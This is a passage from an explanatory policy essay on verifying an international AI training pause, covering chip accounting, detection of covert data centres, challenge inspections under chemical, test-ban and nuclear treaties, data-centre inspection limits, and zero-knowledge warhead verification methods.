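If the balance shows that chips are missing, inspectors have to find them. At the computing-to-power ratio of Meta's Eagle Mountain data centre, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw about 1,300 megawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. A single site of that size would need large substations and rows of cooling equipment, and satellites would almost certainly detect it. Newer chips do more work per watt, but the site would still need too much power to hide.

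A careful cheat would therefore split the chips among many sites. Scher and Thiergart's covert sites of 5,000 chips would each draw about 4.5 megawatts, roughly as much as a medium-sized factory. Hiding 1.5 million H100-equivalents would take 300 such sites. Even if each site had only a 1 per cent chance of being discovered in a year, the probability of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 per cent, if the chances were independent. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a disguise that fooled analysts at one site would probably fool them at the next.

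Satellite studies of AI data centres have mostly measured known sites. Epoch's estimates from cooling equipment are little help in judging how likely an unknown site is to be found. Even at a known site, tens of thousands of chips could go unnoticed within the estimates' usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4. For Eagle Mountain, the estimate ranges from 108,000 to 211,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records can narrow the search. A data centre that trains day and night uses a large, steady supply of power, and it needs a grid connection and transformers that a warehouse does not. Its owner could avoid the grid by burning gas on site, but would then need a pipeline, and the site would give off more heat. Other governments would seldom see a rival's utility records, but they could still photograph power lines and substations from above.

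Purchases can also give inspectors a lead, as they did with Iraq's biological weapons. A covert data centre needs network switches, optical cables, chillers and backup generators, and the companies that supply them often have other customers and other governments monitoring them. A warehouse whose operator buys enough fast network equipment to connect thousands of chips would deserve a closer look. Purchases are a weaker lead when a country makes its own equipment.

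Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police combine all these sources with mandatory reporting and challenge inspections. Some of this could start without a treaty. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that the US government make export-control enforcement a top intelligence priority and set up a joint team to analyse chip smuggling. It also proposed a role for whistleblowers.

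A hidden project needs people to buy the chips, run the buildings and train the models, and any of them might talk. Suppose that 500 people know enough to expose it, and that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one comes forward that year is 1 − 0.995^500, or 92 per cent. With 100 people it is 39 per cent. In a state that watches its scientists closely and punishes their families, each person's chance of talking might be ten times lower, which would reduce the 92 per cent to 22 per cent. These rates are guesses, since nobody has measured them for secret AI projects.

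Researchers are probably the most useful people to watch. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier AI research, and propose that inspectors interview them. If dozens of a country's best researchers stopped publishing and left their jobs at the same time, that would be worth investigating even if satellites had found no suspicious buildings.

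### How small a gap is small enough

The accounting methods used in nuclear inspections transfer well to chips, but the methods for detecting material as it leaves a site do not, because chips don't set off radiation detectors or leave particles for a laboratory to find.

Even a very good count can leave enough chips for a large run. For a world with 200 million H100-equivalents, and 40 per cent utilization, the figures are:

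| Share missing | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 15 minutes | 1 day |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| 0.004% | 8,000 | 4 days | 1 year |
| 0.0005% | 965 | 30 days | 8 years |

Even if governments found 99.9 per cent of the chips, which would be a remarkable achievement, the rest could still perform 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. To make that much computation take a year, governments could miss only about one chip in 25,000.

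Plan A can tolerate a larger gap while declared projects keep advancing, because a covert project with under 1 per cent of the world's chips should fall further behind them. In a training pause, the declared projects stop advancing, so a hidden project could overtake every declared model with one sufficiently large run.

Verification could also miss some computing at declared sites. Larsen and Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, propose that AI companies log all their chip-hours by type of work. They think extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. For a company with two million H100-equivalents, 6 per cent is the computing power of 120,000 H100s, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 24 days.

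A chip balance can therefore set an upper bound on the size of a secret project, but it is unlikely to be exact enough to rule one out. When a supplier's invoice or an informant points to a particular building, inspectors need to be able to enter and examine it.

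## Challenge inspections of weapons sites and data centres

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, whether or not it is a declared site. The accused state must let the inspectors in.

### From request to report

The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The request gives the country, the type of site and the suspected violation, but the accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three-quarters of all its members, or 31, to vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A powerful state can't protect an ally by itself, since the inspection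 goes ahead if at least 11 members don't vote against it.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state, or host, learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry, usually an airport. The accuser draws a perimeter around the site, at least ten metres outside any building. If the host objects, it can propose another perimeter that encloses all of the first. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the later deadlines. The host must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. The two sides can then negotiate the perimeter for up to 72 hours, after which the host's perimeter applies. Inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of arriving, so a host given the minimum notice has up to five days to prepare. At most declared sites, the limit is about 39 hours instead of 108.

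To stop the host from emptying the building in the meantime, the treaty requires it to record every vehicle that leaves, starting no later than 12 hours after the team enters the country. That deadline can fall 24 hours after the notice. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over the monitoring. They can film the traffic, examine departing vehicles within limits, and take air and soil samples in a band 50 metres wide around the site. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site.

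Inside the site, inspectors work under managed access, a set of rules that lets the host protect secrets while still allowing them to check compliance. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances or their breakdown products. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a sample of rooms instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered has no banned purpose.

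The inspectors have 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. They submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning and a final report within 30 days of the inspection. The final report covers what they found and how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

### An inspection that needs 30 votes

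Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection could start only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members voted for it within 96 hours of the request (CTBTO, 2023). Twenty-two members could therefore block an inspection by voting no or abstaining. The request would also have to rest on data from the monitoring network or on technical information that a state had gathered lawfully, so an informant's story would not be enough.

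The accused state hears about the request within six hours. The team must arrive within six days and start work within another three, so the state has up to nine days' warning. This matters less than it would at a chemical plant, because nobody can remove the remains of an underground explosion.

Up to 40 people can search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across. For the first 25 days, they may fly over the area, take samples, measure radiation and listen for aftershocks. They can then use ground-penetrating radar and other methods of finding cavities, unless a majority of the Council votes to stop. Drilling requires a separate majority vote in favour. The inspection lasts up to 60 days, and the Council can add another 70. The host can declare restricted sites of up to 4 square kilometres each, covering no more than 50 square kilometres in total, or 5 per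 cent of the largest permitted area.

These limits would have made it hard to inspect the sites of both small seismic events in China in June 2020. Their published coordinates are nearly 60 kilometres apart, so a single inspection could not have covered both, and no state has to accept two inspections at once.

No one can request a test-ban inspection until the treaty enters into force, but the CTBTO has rehearsed one. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes a five-week exercise in Jordan in November and December 2014. In the scenario, the monitoring network detected a magnitude 4 event and then xenon-133 from a fictional country, Maridia. Forty inspectors searched 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea. They marked 29 areas of interest from the air and the ground, and within ten days were concentrating on two. One was an old quarry with fractured buildings,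 freshly ploughed land and a pipe with wires coming out of it.

Maridia quickly declared the quarry a restricted site and delayed the team's drilling machines for a few days. It blamed the tremor on an earthquake and the xenon on a factory that made medical isotopes. But the inspectors' soil gas samples also contained argon-37. This forms when neutrons from an explosion hit calcium in the ground, so a distant isotope factory would not explain it. Maridia still denied everything, and the inspectors could only report the facts and leave the member states to judge them.

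The exercise took four years to prepare and used 150 tonnes of equipment, according to the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014). Lassina Zerbo, then the organization's head, overstated the result when he said it had shown that hiding a nuclear explosion was "absolutely hopeless". There was no real explosion, so the people who wrote the scenario decided what evidence there was to find. The exercise is good evidence that a large team can get its equipment into the field and work with an obstructive host, but it gives little indication of how likely inspectors would be to catch a careful tester.

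### When the inspectors make the request

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection without an accusation from any state. Its model safeguards agreement of 1972 allows this if the agency considers the information from a state inadequate. The agency must first consult the state, and needs the state's agreement to visit additional places. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can decide that access is essential and urgent. If the state still refuses, the board can report it to the UN Security Council.

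The IAEA's 1993 request to see two North Korean waste sites was a special inspection. The Board backed the request and reported North Korea to the Security Council when it refused, but the inspectors never got the access they had asked for. A special inspection in Romania the year before had gone smoothly because a new government invited the agency to examine nuclear work that the old one had hidden. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria allowed one visit and then refused more, but the IAEA never called for a special inspection.

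| | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection | IAEA special inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Any member state | Any member state | The IAEA |
| Vote | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to start it | None needed to ask; the Board can demand access |
| Warning before arrival | At least 12 hours | Up to about six days | No fixed period |
| Longest stay | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | 130 days | No fixed limit |

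### Why no state has used the chemical procedure

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The right to request one may deter governments from cheating, because they know inspectors could arrive almost anywhere at short notice. Alternatively, states may be unwilling to use the right. Either explanation could account for the lack of inspections, so cases where governments believed a member was cheating provide better evidence.

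Syria is the clearest of these. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that its government kept using chemical weapons after the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. In April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. Two years later, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described a request as "uncharted territory". Governments relied on other OPCW investigations into the attacks and the gaps in Syria's declaration. Britain made a similar choice in 2018 after a nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, which it blamed on Russia. It asked the OPCW to analyse samples but did not request an inspection in Russia.

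A government has good reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. It has to name a site and explain its suspicion, which may expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can detect. The accused can retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's own laboratories. A search that finds nothing would also embarrass the accuser, even if inspectors were likely to miss a violation. Suppose the accuser thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a site is in violation, and that inspectors arriving after five days' warning would find a violation 30 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a clean inspection lowers the probability of a violation only to 41 per cent, but the accused would present the result as proof of innocence.

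*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) observes that states tend not to invoke challenge inspections against a violator whose patron is a great power. Russia, Syria's patron, could not have blocked a request with its own vote. Its influence came from its ability to retaliate against the accuser and dispute the findings.

States' unwillingness therefore explains the record better than deterrence does. The right may still have deterred some governments, but it did not deter Syria's, and it probably deters less the longer it goes unused. The OPCW was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). It may have to pause its work on destroying weapons in Syria.

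### Inside a data centre

Suppose a training pause includes the same right, and inspectors arrive at a data centre whose owner has declared 10,000 H100s running a chatbot. At eight chips to a server, there should be 1,250 servers. To check the equipment, a small team could count the servers in a day, then open a random selection and compare the serial numbers with the declaration.

Inspectors can check the chip count against the site's power draw. At the ratio Epoch AI found for Meta's Eagle Mountain, 10,000 H100s would need about 9 megawatts. If the site draws 12, the extra 3 megawatts could supply some 3,300 undeclared chips in a room the inspectors haven't seen. The cooling may also be inefficient, so the inspectors would follow the cables and pipes to see where they lead.

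Inspectors can tell from the network cables what the chips could do together. Training a large model takes fast links between thousands of chips, so a hall wired as many small, separate groups would be poorly suited to it. A treaty could require owners to remove the links between groups, and inspectors could confirm this by eye and seal the empty sockets. But serving large models also takes fast links between chips, so the permitted groups might have to be fairly big. If the links are still in place, inspectors can conclude only that the site could train a large model, not that it is doing so.

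The inspectors can't see which computation is running. A rack of chips makes the same noise and gives off much the same heat whether it is training or answering questions. The owner can show them a list of current jobs, but the owner's software produces it. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state cannot reliably learn in detail what another state is computing unless that state cooperates. They rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today, though they think five years of serious effort could change that.

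Managed access, as the chemical treaty defines it, would make data centres even harder to inspect. At a chemical plant, the host can log off a computer that may hold trade secrets, and inspectors can still sample the tanks and pipes for the banned substance. In a data centre, inspectors need to examine the computers themselves, so letting the host cover them and log them off would deny inspectors the evidence. An AI agreement would therefore need its own list of what the host may hide, along with other ways to check whatever the host hides.

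The inspectors could also question the staff. An engineer who says the site only serves a chatbot should be able to explain how the team handles a sudden rush of users, and the answers of several engineers should agree. Baker and colleagues consider this method fairly simple to set up but are unsure how well it would work against people prepared to lie.

Asking such questions would take experts, who are expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The researchers also expect AI to change so fast that inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, whereas the chemical weapons treaty's 1997 rules still largely hold.

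### How long the evidence lasts

A late inspection is still worthwhile if the evidence is still there. Radioactive gases disappear at a known rate. If half of a gas decays in h days, the fraction left after t days is

2^(−t/h).

For xenon-133, h is 5.24, while argon-37 decays much more slowly, with an h of 35. After the nine days that a test-ban team may take to start work, 30 per cent of the xenon and 84 per cent of the argon remain. After 30 days, 2 per cent of the xenon and 55 per cent of the argon remain. Very sensitive instruments can detect very small fractions of the original gas, as the Japanese station did when it detected xenon from North Korea's 2013 test with less than a thousandth left. Drilling can still reach longer-lived radioactive material underground after the gases have gone.

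Chemical traces can last for years. In 1992 investigators took soil samples from a Kurdish village in Iraq that aircraft had bombed almost four years earlier, and a British laboratory found breakdown products of sarin in the samples. A host can scrub or demolish a building but would find it hard to remove every trace.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | How a cheat could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-133 | Weeks | Seal the shaft so that less gas escapes |
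| Argon-37 | Months | Seal the shaft so that less gas escapes |
| Chemical residues | Often years | Clean or demolish the building |
| Chips and cables | Until someone moves them | Load them onto trucks |
| Model weights | Until someone deletes them | Copy them elsewhere and erase the original |
| The owner's logs | Until someone deletes them | Erase or rewrite them |
| The power company's records | Often years | Persuade or order the company to change them |

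The chips are the most durable evidence in a data centre, but they can be removed. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers holding 10,000 chips weigh about 160 tonnes, which eight trucks could carry at 20 tonnes each. If two workers need half an hour to remove a server, 100 workers could clear the building in about 13 hours. That is within the 24 hours when a host under the chemical treaty might not yet be recording what leaves the site. The host would still have to explain the empty racks and the large power connection.

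The weights are far easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and the chemical treaty's inspectors may not search people who leave the site. A network link of 100 gigabits a second could send the file abroad in under three minutes. A developer who deletes the weights at one site still has the model if there is a copy anywhere else, whereas a state that destroys a hidden stock of nerve agent to fool inspectors no longer has the weapon.

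Some records are outside the owner's control. The power company bills the site and may keep hourly readings for years. One megawatt for 30 days, or 720 megawatt-hours, is enough for a training run of roughly 10^24 FLOP on H100s. If a site that was supposed to be switched off was billed for that much electricity, the owner can't erase the power company's record by wiping the site's disks. Gas and water suppliers have similar records. For a site that stays open, customers' invoices help show how much inference it sold, although free services and a company's own use leave fewer outside records.

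These records are most useful in a country where the government can't rewrite them. If the government owns the power company, it can alter the bills as easily as a data centre can alter its logs. Verifiers would do better to receive copies of the readings every day, long before any dispute, and store them abroad. The government also can't alter satellite images taken by other countries. However, none of these sources can distinguish training from inference at a busy site.

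### Visits, alarms and demands for records

Inspectors could avoid the need for an accusation by visiting at random. If visits average r a year and a training run lasts T days, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is

1 − e^(−rT/365).

If random visits average one a month, the chance that at least one falls during a training run is 63 per cent for a 30-day run but only 6 per cent for a two-day run. Weekly visits raise these figures to 99 per cent and 25 per cent. Even when a visit falls during a run, the host may stop the training and run a chatbot instead while the inspector waits at the gate. Random visits are therefore better for checking chips and cables, which a host can't rearrange in a few minutes, than for checking what the chips are running.

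Resident inspectors would not have to wait at the gate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Resident inspectors could watch a few very large data centres in the same way, but would be expensive at hundreds of smaller ones. The inspectors would also need sensors to track the computing.

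Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose triggering challenge inspections automatically. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and an anomaly would start an inspection without any state having to accuse another. This would address the reluctance to make accusations that has kept the chemical weapons procedure unused.

False alarms could overwhelm such a system. Suppose the network tests 1,000 data centres every day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about the rate Kimpson and colleagues got in their simulations of a full day's power records. It would raise an average of one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. The OPCW managed about 240 industry inspections a year before the pandemic. An alarm should therefore lead first to a request for an explanation. If owners could explain nine out of ten of these false alarms, inspectors would visit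 about 37 innocent sites a year, which is more realistic. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave setting the triggers to later work.

An automatic trigger also can't make a state admit inspectors. In 1993 the IAEA didn't need another state to accuse North Korea before asking for an inspection, and North Korea still turned its inspectors away. States would have to agree beforehand that refusing an inspection counts as a violation and decide what the consequences would be. Otherwise they would argue over how to respond to a refusal instead of whether to request an inspection.

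Inspectors could also pick a group of chips and an hour some weeks earlier, and require the owner to produce the record of what those chips did. Shavit's scheme, in which chips save fingerprints of their weights at random moments, works this way. Baker and colleagues would also check that all the declared work adds up to the total expected from power meters and other sensors. Stopping a training run when inspectors arrive would no longer hide it, because they would ask for records of past work. But the owner must have saved the records at the time in a form it can't change later, and the inspectors must be able to test them by repeating some of the work. A missing record would have to count against the owner, with some allowance for broken equipment. Inspectors would still need physical searches to find undeclared chips, which would have no records to demand.

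### How much notice is too much

Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't suggest a notice period, but the speed at which evidence disappears gives a rough guide.

An inspection of chips and cables at 12 hours' notice is still useful if someone watches the exits from the moment the host learns of it. Satellites and pre-installed cameras at declared sites could do some of this. Without such a watch, a well-organised host could remove thousands of chips before the team arrived. Under the chemical treaty, five days can pass before inspectors get inside. That would be far too long, since the host could also rewire the hall and rehearse its staff.

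Even an hour's notice is too long to catch training in progress, because an operator can save a run, stop it and load a chatbot within minutes. Only inspectors or sensors already on the site would be quick enough. The Additional Protocol's two-hour notice is a partial precedent, since it applies when IAEA inspectors are already at the nuclear site.

Inspectors can allow more time when they demand records. A day should be enough for an honest owner to find the right files, and the extra hours don't help a dishonest owner if the owner committed to the files' contents weeks earlier. Without that commitment, no notice period is short enough to prevent tampering, because the owner could have rewritten the logs before the inspectors asked.

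## Checking warheads without revealing their design

If two countries agreed to dismantle 500 nuclear warheads each, inspectors would have to confirm that each object being dismantled was a real warhead. Otherwise, a country could dismantle a dummy and secretly keep the weapon. But the measurements that best identify a warhead, such as the shape of its core and its mix of isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights), also help show how to build one. If the country covered the secret parts, as managed access allows at a chemical plant, inspectors could not take those measurements.

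Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, also counted the warheads on deployed missiles, but not those in storage. It expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state. The evidence for the methods below therefore comes from simulations and laboratory tests.

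### The box with two lights

One way to check a warhead is to test for a few properties, or attributes, that the two sides have agreed are not secret. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system, to confirm that an object contained more than a minimum mass of plutonium with a suitable isotopic mix. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host then knows exactly which fakes will pass. If the minimum were 2 kg and the warhead held 4 kg, the host could keep half the plutonium and still pass.

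A template check is harder to fool. Inspectors take a detailed radiation measurement of a warhead they believe is real and compare other objects of the same type with it. Missing or substituted material should change the measurement. But such a detailed measurement is itself highly classified.

The traditional solution is an information barrier, an instrument that takes the full measurement, analyses it internally and shows only a green or a red light. The host has to be sure that it does not store or transmit the secret data, and the inspector that it does not show green for everything. Each side fears that the other has tampered with the electronics, and neither can fully check. Kowitt and colleagues note that a modern chip may contain millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, whose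 parts are larger, but both sides would still have to trust the software.

### A measurement with a known answer

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed never recording the secret in the first place. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where it means a procedure that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that two objects are the same. An earlier paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, sets out the steps:

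1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a deployment site. The reference and the object under test go into sealed containers.
2. The two sides agree on a number N, which is the count a neutron detector would reach with nothing in front of it.
3. The inspector announces how to turn the containers and where to put the detectors.
4. The host knows the design, so it can work out how many neutrons will reach each detector through a real warhead. In private, it preloads each detector with N minus that number.
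5. The host offers two sets of preloaded detectors. The inspector decides which set to use with the reference and which with the test object.
6. Both objects receive the same dose of neutrons, and the two sides read the detectors.

Each detector contains superheated droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The detectors have no electronics to hack, and an opaque cover hides the preload until the measurement is over.

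Suppose there are three detectors and N is 1,000. The fake has a lighter metal in one place, which lets 120 extra neutrons reach detector A.

| Detector | Neutrons through a real warhead | Preload | Total for a real warhead | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,120 |
| B | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The numbers 300, 550 and 800 form a crude picture of the warhead, but the inspector sees only 1,000 at each of the three detectors, a number both sides knew beforehand. The inspector can identify the fake because detector A shows a different number.

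In practice the totals vary because neutrons arrive at random. Their counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. This variation could have revealed the design if the host had put exactly 700 bubbles in detector A and exactly 200 in C, because only the measured neutrons would then vary. Over many repeats, the standard deviation of the totals would be √300, or about 17, at A and √800, or about 28, at C. The inspector could square those figures to get the hidden neutron counts.

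The host prevents this by using neutrons to make the preload, so that the preload varies at random too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so every total has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32, whether the split is 300 and 700 or 800 and 200. The inspector could have produced the same figures with a random-number generator, so they contain no information about the warhead. The fake's 1,120 is nearly four standard deviations above the mean, which would rarely happen by chance.

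### Why a cheat cannot prepare for the test

The host could try to hide the fake by preloading detector A with 580 bubbles instead of 700. The fake would then bring it to 1,000. But if the inspector used that detector with the reference warhead, the total would be only 880. The host's best plan is to prepare one set for the real warhead and one for the fake, which gives a one in two chance that the inspector matches them up correctly.

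If the two sides repeat the test with fresh detectors and a fresh random choice, the chance that the cheat passes k rounds is

2^(−k).

The chance that cheating goes undetected is 50 per cent after one round, about 3 per cent after five and 0.1 per cent after ten. Four rounds give a 94 per cent chance of detection. Random sampling of a large stock takes far more checks because most of the items sampled are legitimate, whereas every round here tests the suspect object.

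The formula assumes that a mismatch always shows. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, allow for a chance β that it goes unnoticed. They also consider testing several objects against one reference. With n items in total, a host whose test objects are all fakes prepares one set of detectors for the reference and n − 1 sets for the fakes. The inspector gives the reference the right set with probability 1/n, so the host escapes with probability

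1/n + (1 − 1/n) × β.

With a β of 0.1, this is 19 per cent for ten items and 55 per cent for two. Five rounds would reduce the two-item figure to about 5 per cent.

Repeating a test is harder for an inspection team than for a computer. A review from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, estimates that one measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could make many more than a few tens of measurements per object.

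They also found that an honest host could reveal secrets through poor equipment. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show only the preload, which is a negative image of the warhead. A container slightly out of line would leave traces of the warhead's edges. Even errors too small to see in one test could add up over hundreds of tests. As a partial remedy, the host could shuffle the detectors before anyone reads them, so the inspector sees how many totals are wrong but not where. Marleau and colleagues warn that even the spread of the wrong totals might reveal something.

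### What the laboratory tests found

Glaser and colleagues first tried the protocol in a computer simulation with 367 detectors and an N of 1,000. The test object was a set of nested shells that weapons scientists use to calibrate imaging equipment, and the fake had lead rings instead of tungsten ones. With the test set to reject 5 per cent of genuine objects, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the fake more than 99 per cent of the time.

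Philippe and colleagues then built a small version. They arranged 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in a pattern under an aluminium hood and put seven bubble detectors behind it. For each arrangement they added up ten exposures, which gave an N of 1,191. An object identical to the reference produced totals that scattered around N as expected. The test clearly detected three of the four altered patterns they tried: one with left and right swapped, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing.

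The fourth pattern had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and the result was less certain. A genuine object would look at least that different 1.3 per cent of the time. An inspector who tolerated 5 per cent false alarms would have rejected the pattern, but one who tolerated only 1 per cent would have accepted it. More neutrons or more rounds would make the result clearer. The experiment shows that preloading works on simple metal shapes, but it used no nuclear material and only one viewing angle.

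Fast neutrons are also poor at distinguishing isotopes. A host might exploit this by replacing weapons-grade plutonium with the less valuable kind that power reactors produce. In 2016, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed a method that responds to each isotope separately (*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*). Atomic nuclei absorb X-rays at specific energies that differ between isotopes. A beam of X-rays passes through the warhead, which absorbs some of the X-rays at those energies. The beam then hits a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts that only the host knows. The foil absorbs and re-emits some of the remaining X-rays, and a single detector measures the re-emitted X-rays.

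If someone has removed plutonium-239 from the warhead, more X-rays reach the foil at that isotope's energies and the foil glows more strongly. The inspector cannot work out the warhead's contents from the glow, because it also depends on the foil's makeup, which the inspector does not know. But a genuine warhead should give the same reading as the reference when both are measured with the same foil.

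Kemp and colleagues simulated this on a model of a Soviet warhead. Two 21-second measurements identified a standard set of fakes with a probability above 99.9 per cent, according to MIT News' *A novel approach to a longstanding challenge in nuclear arms control*. In slides on the method, Danagoulian gives a difference of 14.6 standard deviations for a fake made with lower-grade plutonium.

This method protects the secret less completely, because the readings depend on the warhead and only the foil disguises them. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) simulated such readings without the foil and reconstructed simple nested spheres from 1,030 of them with 1 per cent noise. A real inspection would have a foil and far fewer readings, but the result is a good reason for a treaty to limit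 the number of readings.

In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), Engel and Danagoulian dealt with this by changing the foil each time they turned the object, so that the unknowns always outnumbered the measurements. They used slow neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at characteristic energies. Their reference was a cylinder of 90 per cent molybdenum and 10 per cent tungsten, standing in for two isotopes of plutonium. They detected objects with the wrong proportions using measurements of about five minutes each. A box that matched the cylinder from the front passed the first test but failed when they turned it. However, a warhead's explosives would block most slow neutrons, so the host would first have to take out the plutonium core while inspectors made sure nobody switched it.

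The 2026 test by Kowitt and colleagues used real uranium and went back to an information barrier, this time built without chips. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. It counts neutrons in only two time windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where it does not, and shows the counts on a row of lights. Raw signals that might contain secrets pass through only 15 of the parts. A foil of unknown thickness also disguises the counts.

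The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. These are opposite extremes of enrichment, so a subtler fake would take longer to detect. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the circuit with plutonium or against a fake of the wrong shape. Their neutron source's output also varied by more than 15 per cent in a single day, and they based the result on the two days when it was steady.

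### Where the first warhead comes from

These comparisons show only that two objects match, so if the reference is a dummy, a matching dummy will pass every round. Marleau and colleagues noted that the objects could all be identical to an empty container. They saw no way to do without a reference warhead that inspectors already trusted for some other reason, and thought that establishing this trust might be difficult.

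The usual proposal is for inspectors to arrive unannounced at a missile base, choose a missile at random and take its warhead. A state that depends on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to have put dummies on them.

Suppose the host has put identical dummies on a fraction f of its missiles and hopes to submit more of them for dismantling as real warheads. If inspectors choose m references at random, the chance that all of them are dummies is about f^m. With dummies on half its missiles, the host would succeed 50 per cent of the time against one reference and 12.5 per cent against three. If the references included both dummies and real warheads, they would not match each other. The host would therefore have to disarm much of its force to have a reasonable chance of cheating successfully.

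The argument is weaker for weapons no longer in service. Each template works for only one design, and a retired design is no longer on any missile from which inspectors could take a reference. A radiation check could rule out an empty container, but not a crude dummy with some plutonium inside.

Inspectors would also have to keep control of the reference after choosing it, because the protocol of Glaser and colleagues requires it at every comparison. If dismantling took ten years, both sides would have to guard it with seals and joint custody throughout, and one unexplained broken seal could cast doubt on every later test. Repeating the test would not remove that doubt, because the factor 2^(−k) applies only to the comparison.

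### Showing that a bunker holds no warhead

Checking that a warhead is absent is simpler. If the host is telling the truth, the container holds no secret design to protect, and a basic radiation detector may be enough.

New START used this approach. When a missile carried an object that the host declared non-nuclear, inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from it. Plutonium gives off neutrons steadily. Inspectors first measured the background, and they treated the object as suspicious if its count was more than four standard deviations higher. For a background count of B, the threshold is about

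B + 4√B.

The check does not work for a weapon that contains only uranium, which emits far fewer neutrons. New START also dealt with missiles in known configurations, usually outdoors, and did not cover storage bunkers.

On 8 March 2023, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tested the idea at a former air-defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes an imagined treaty under which Russia and the United States would move their shorter-range nuclear weapons away from the bases that could launch them. Inspectors would then confirm that the storage sites at those bases were empty. Neither country would have to reveal how many weapons it owned or how they worked.

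The inspectors checked four bunkers, each with one closed container, without knowing which held radioactive material. Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues (2023), in *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, report the counts:

| Bunker | Contents | Radiation measured | Count | Count that would raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
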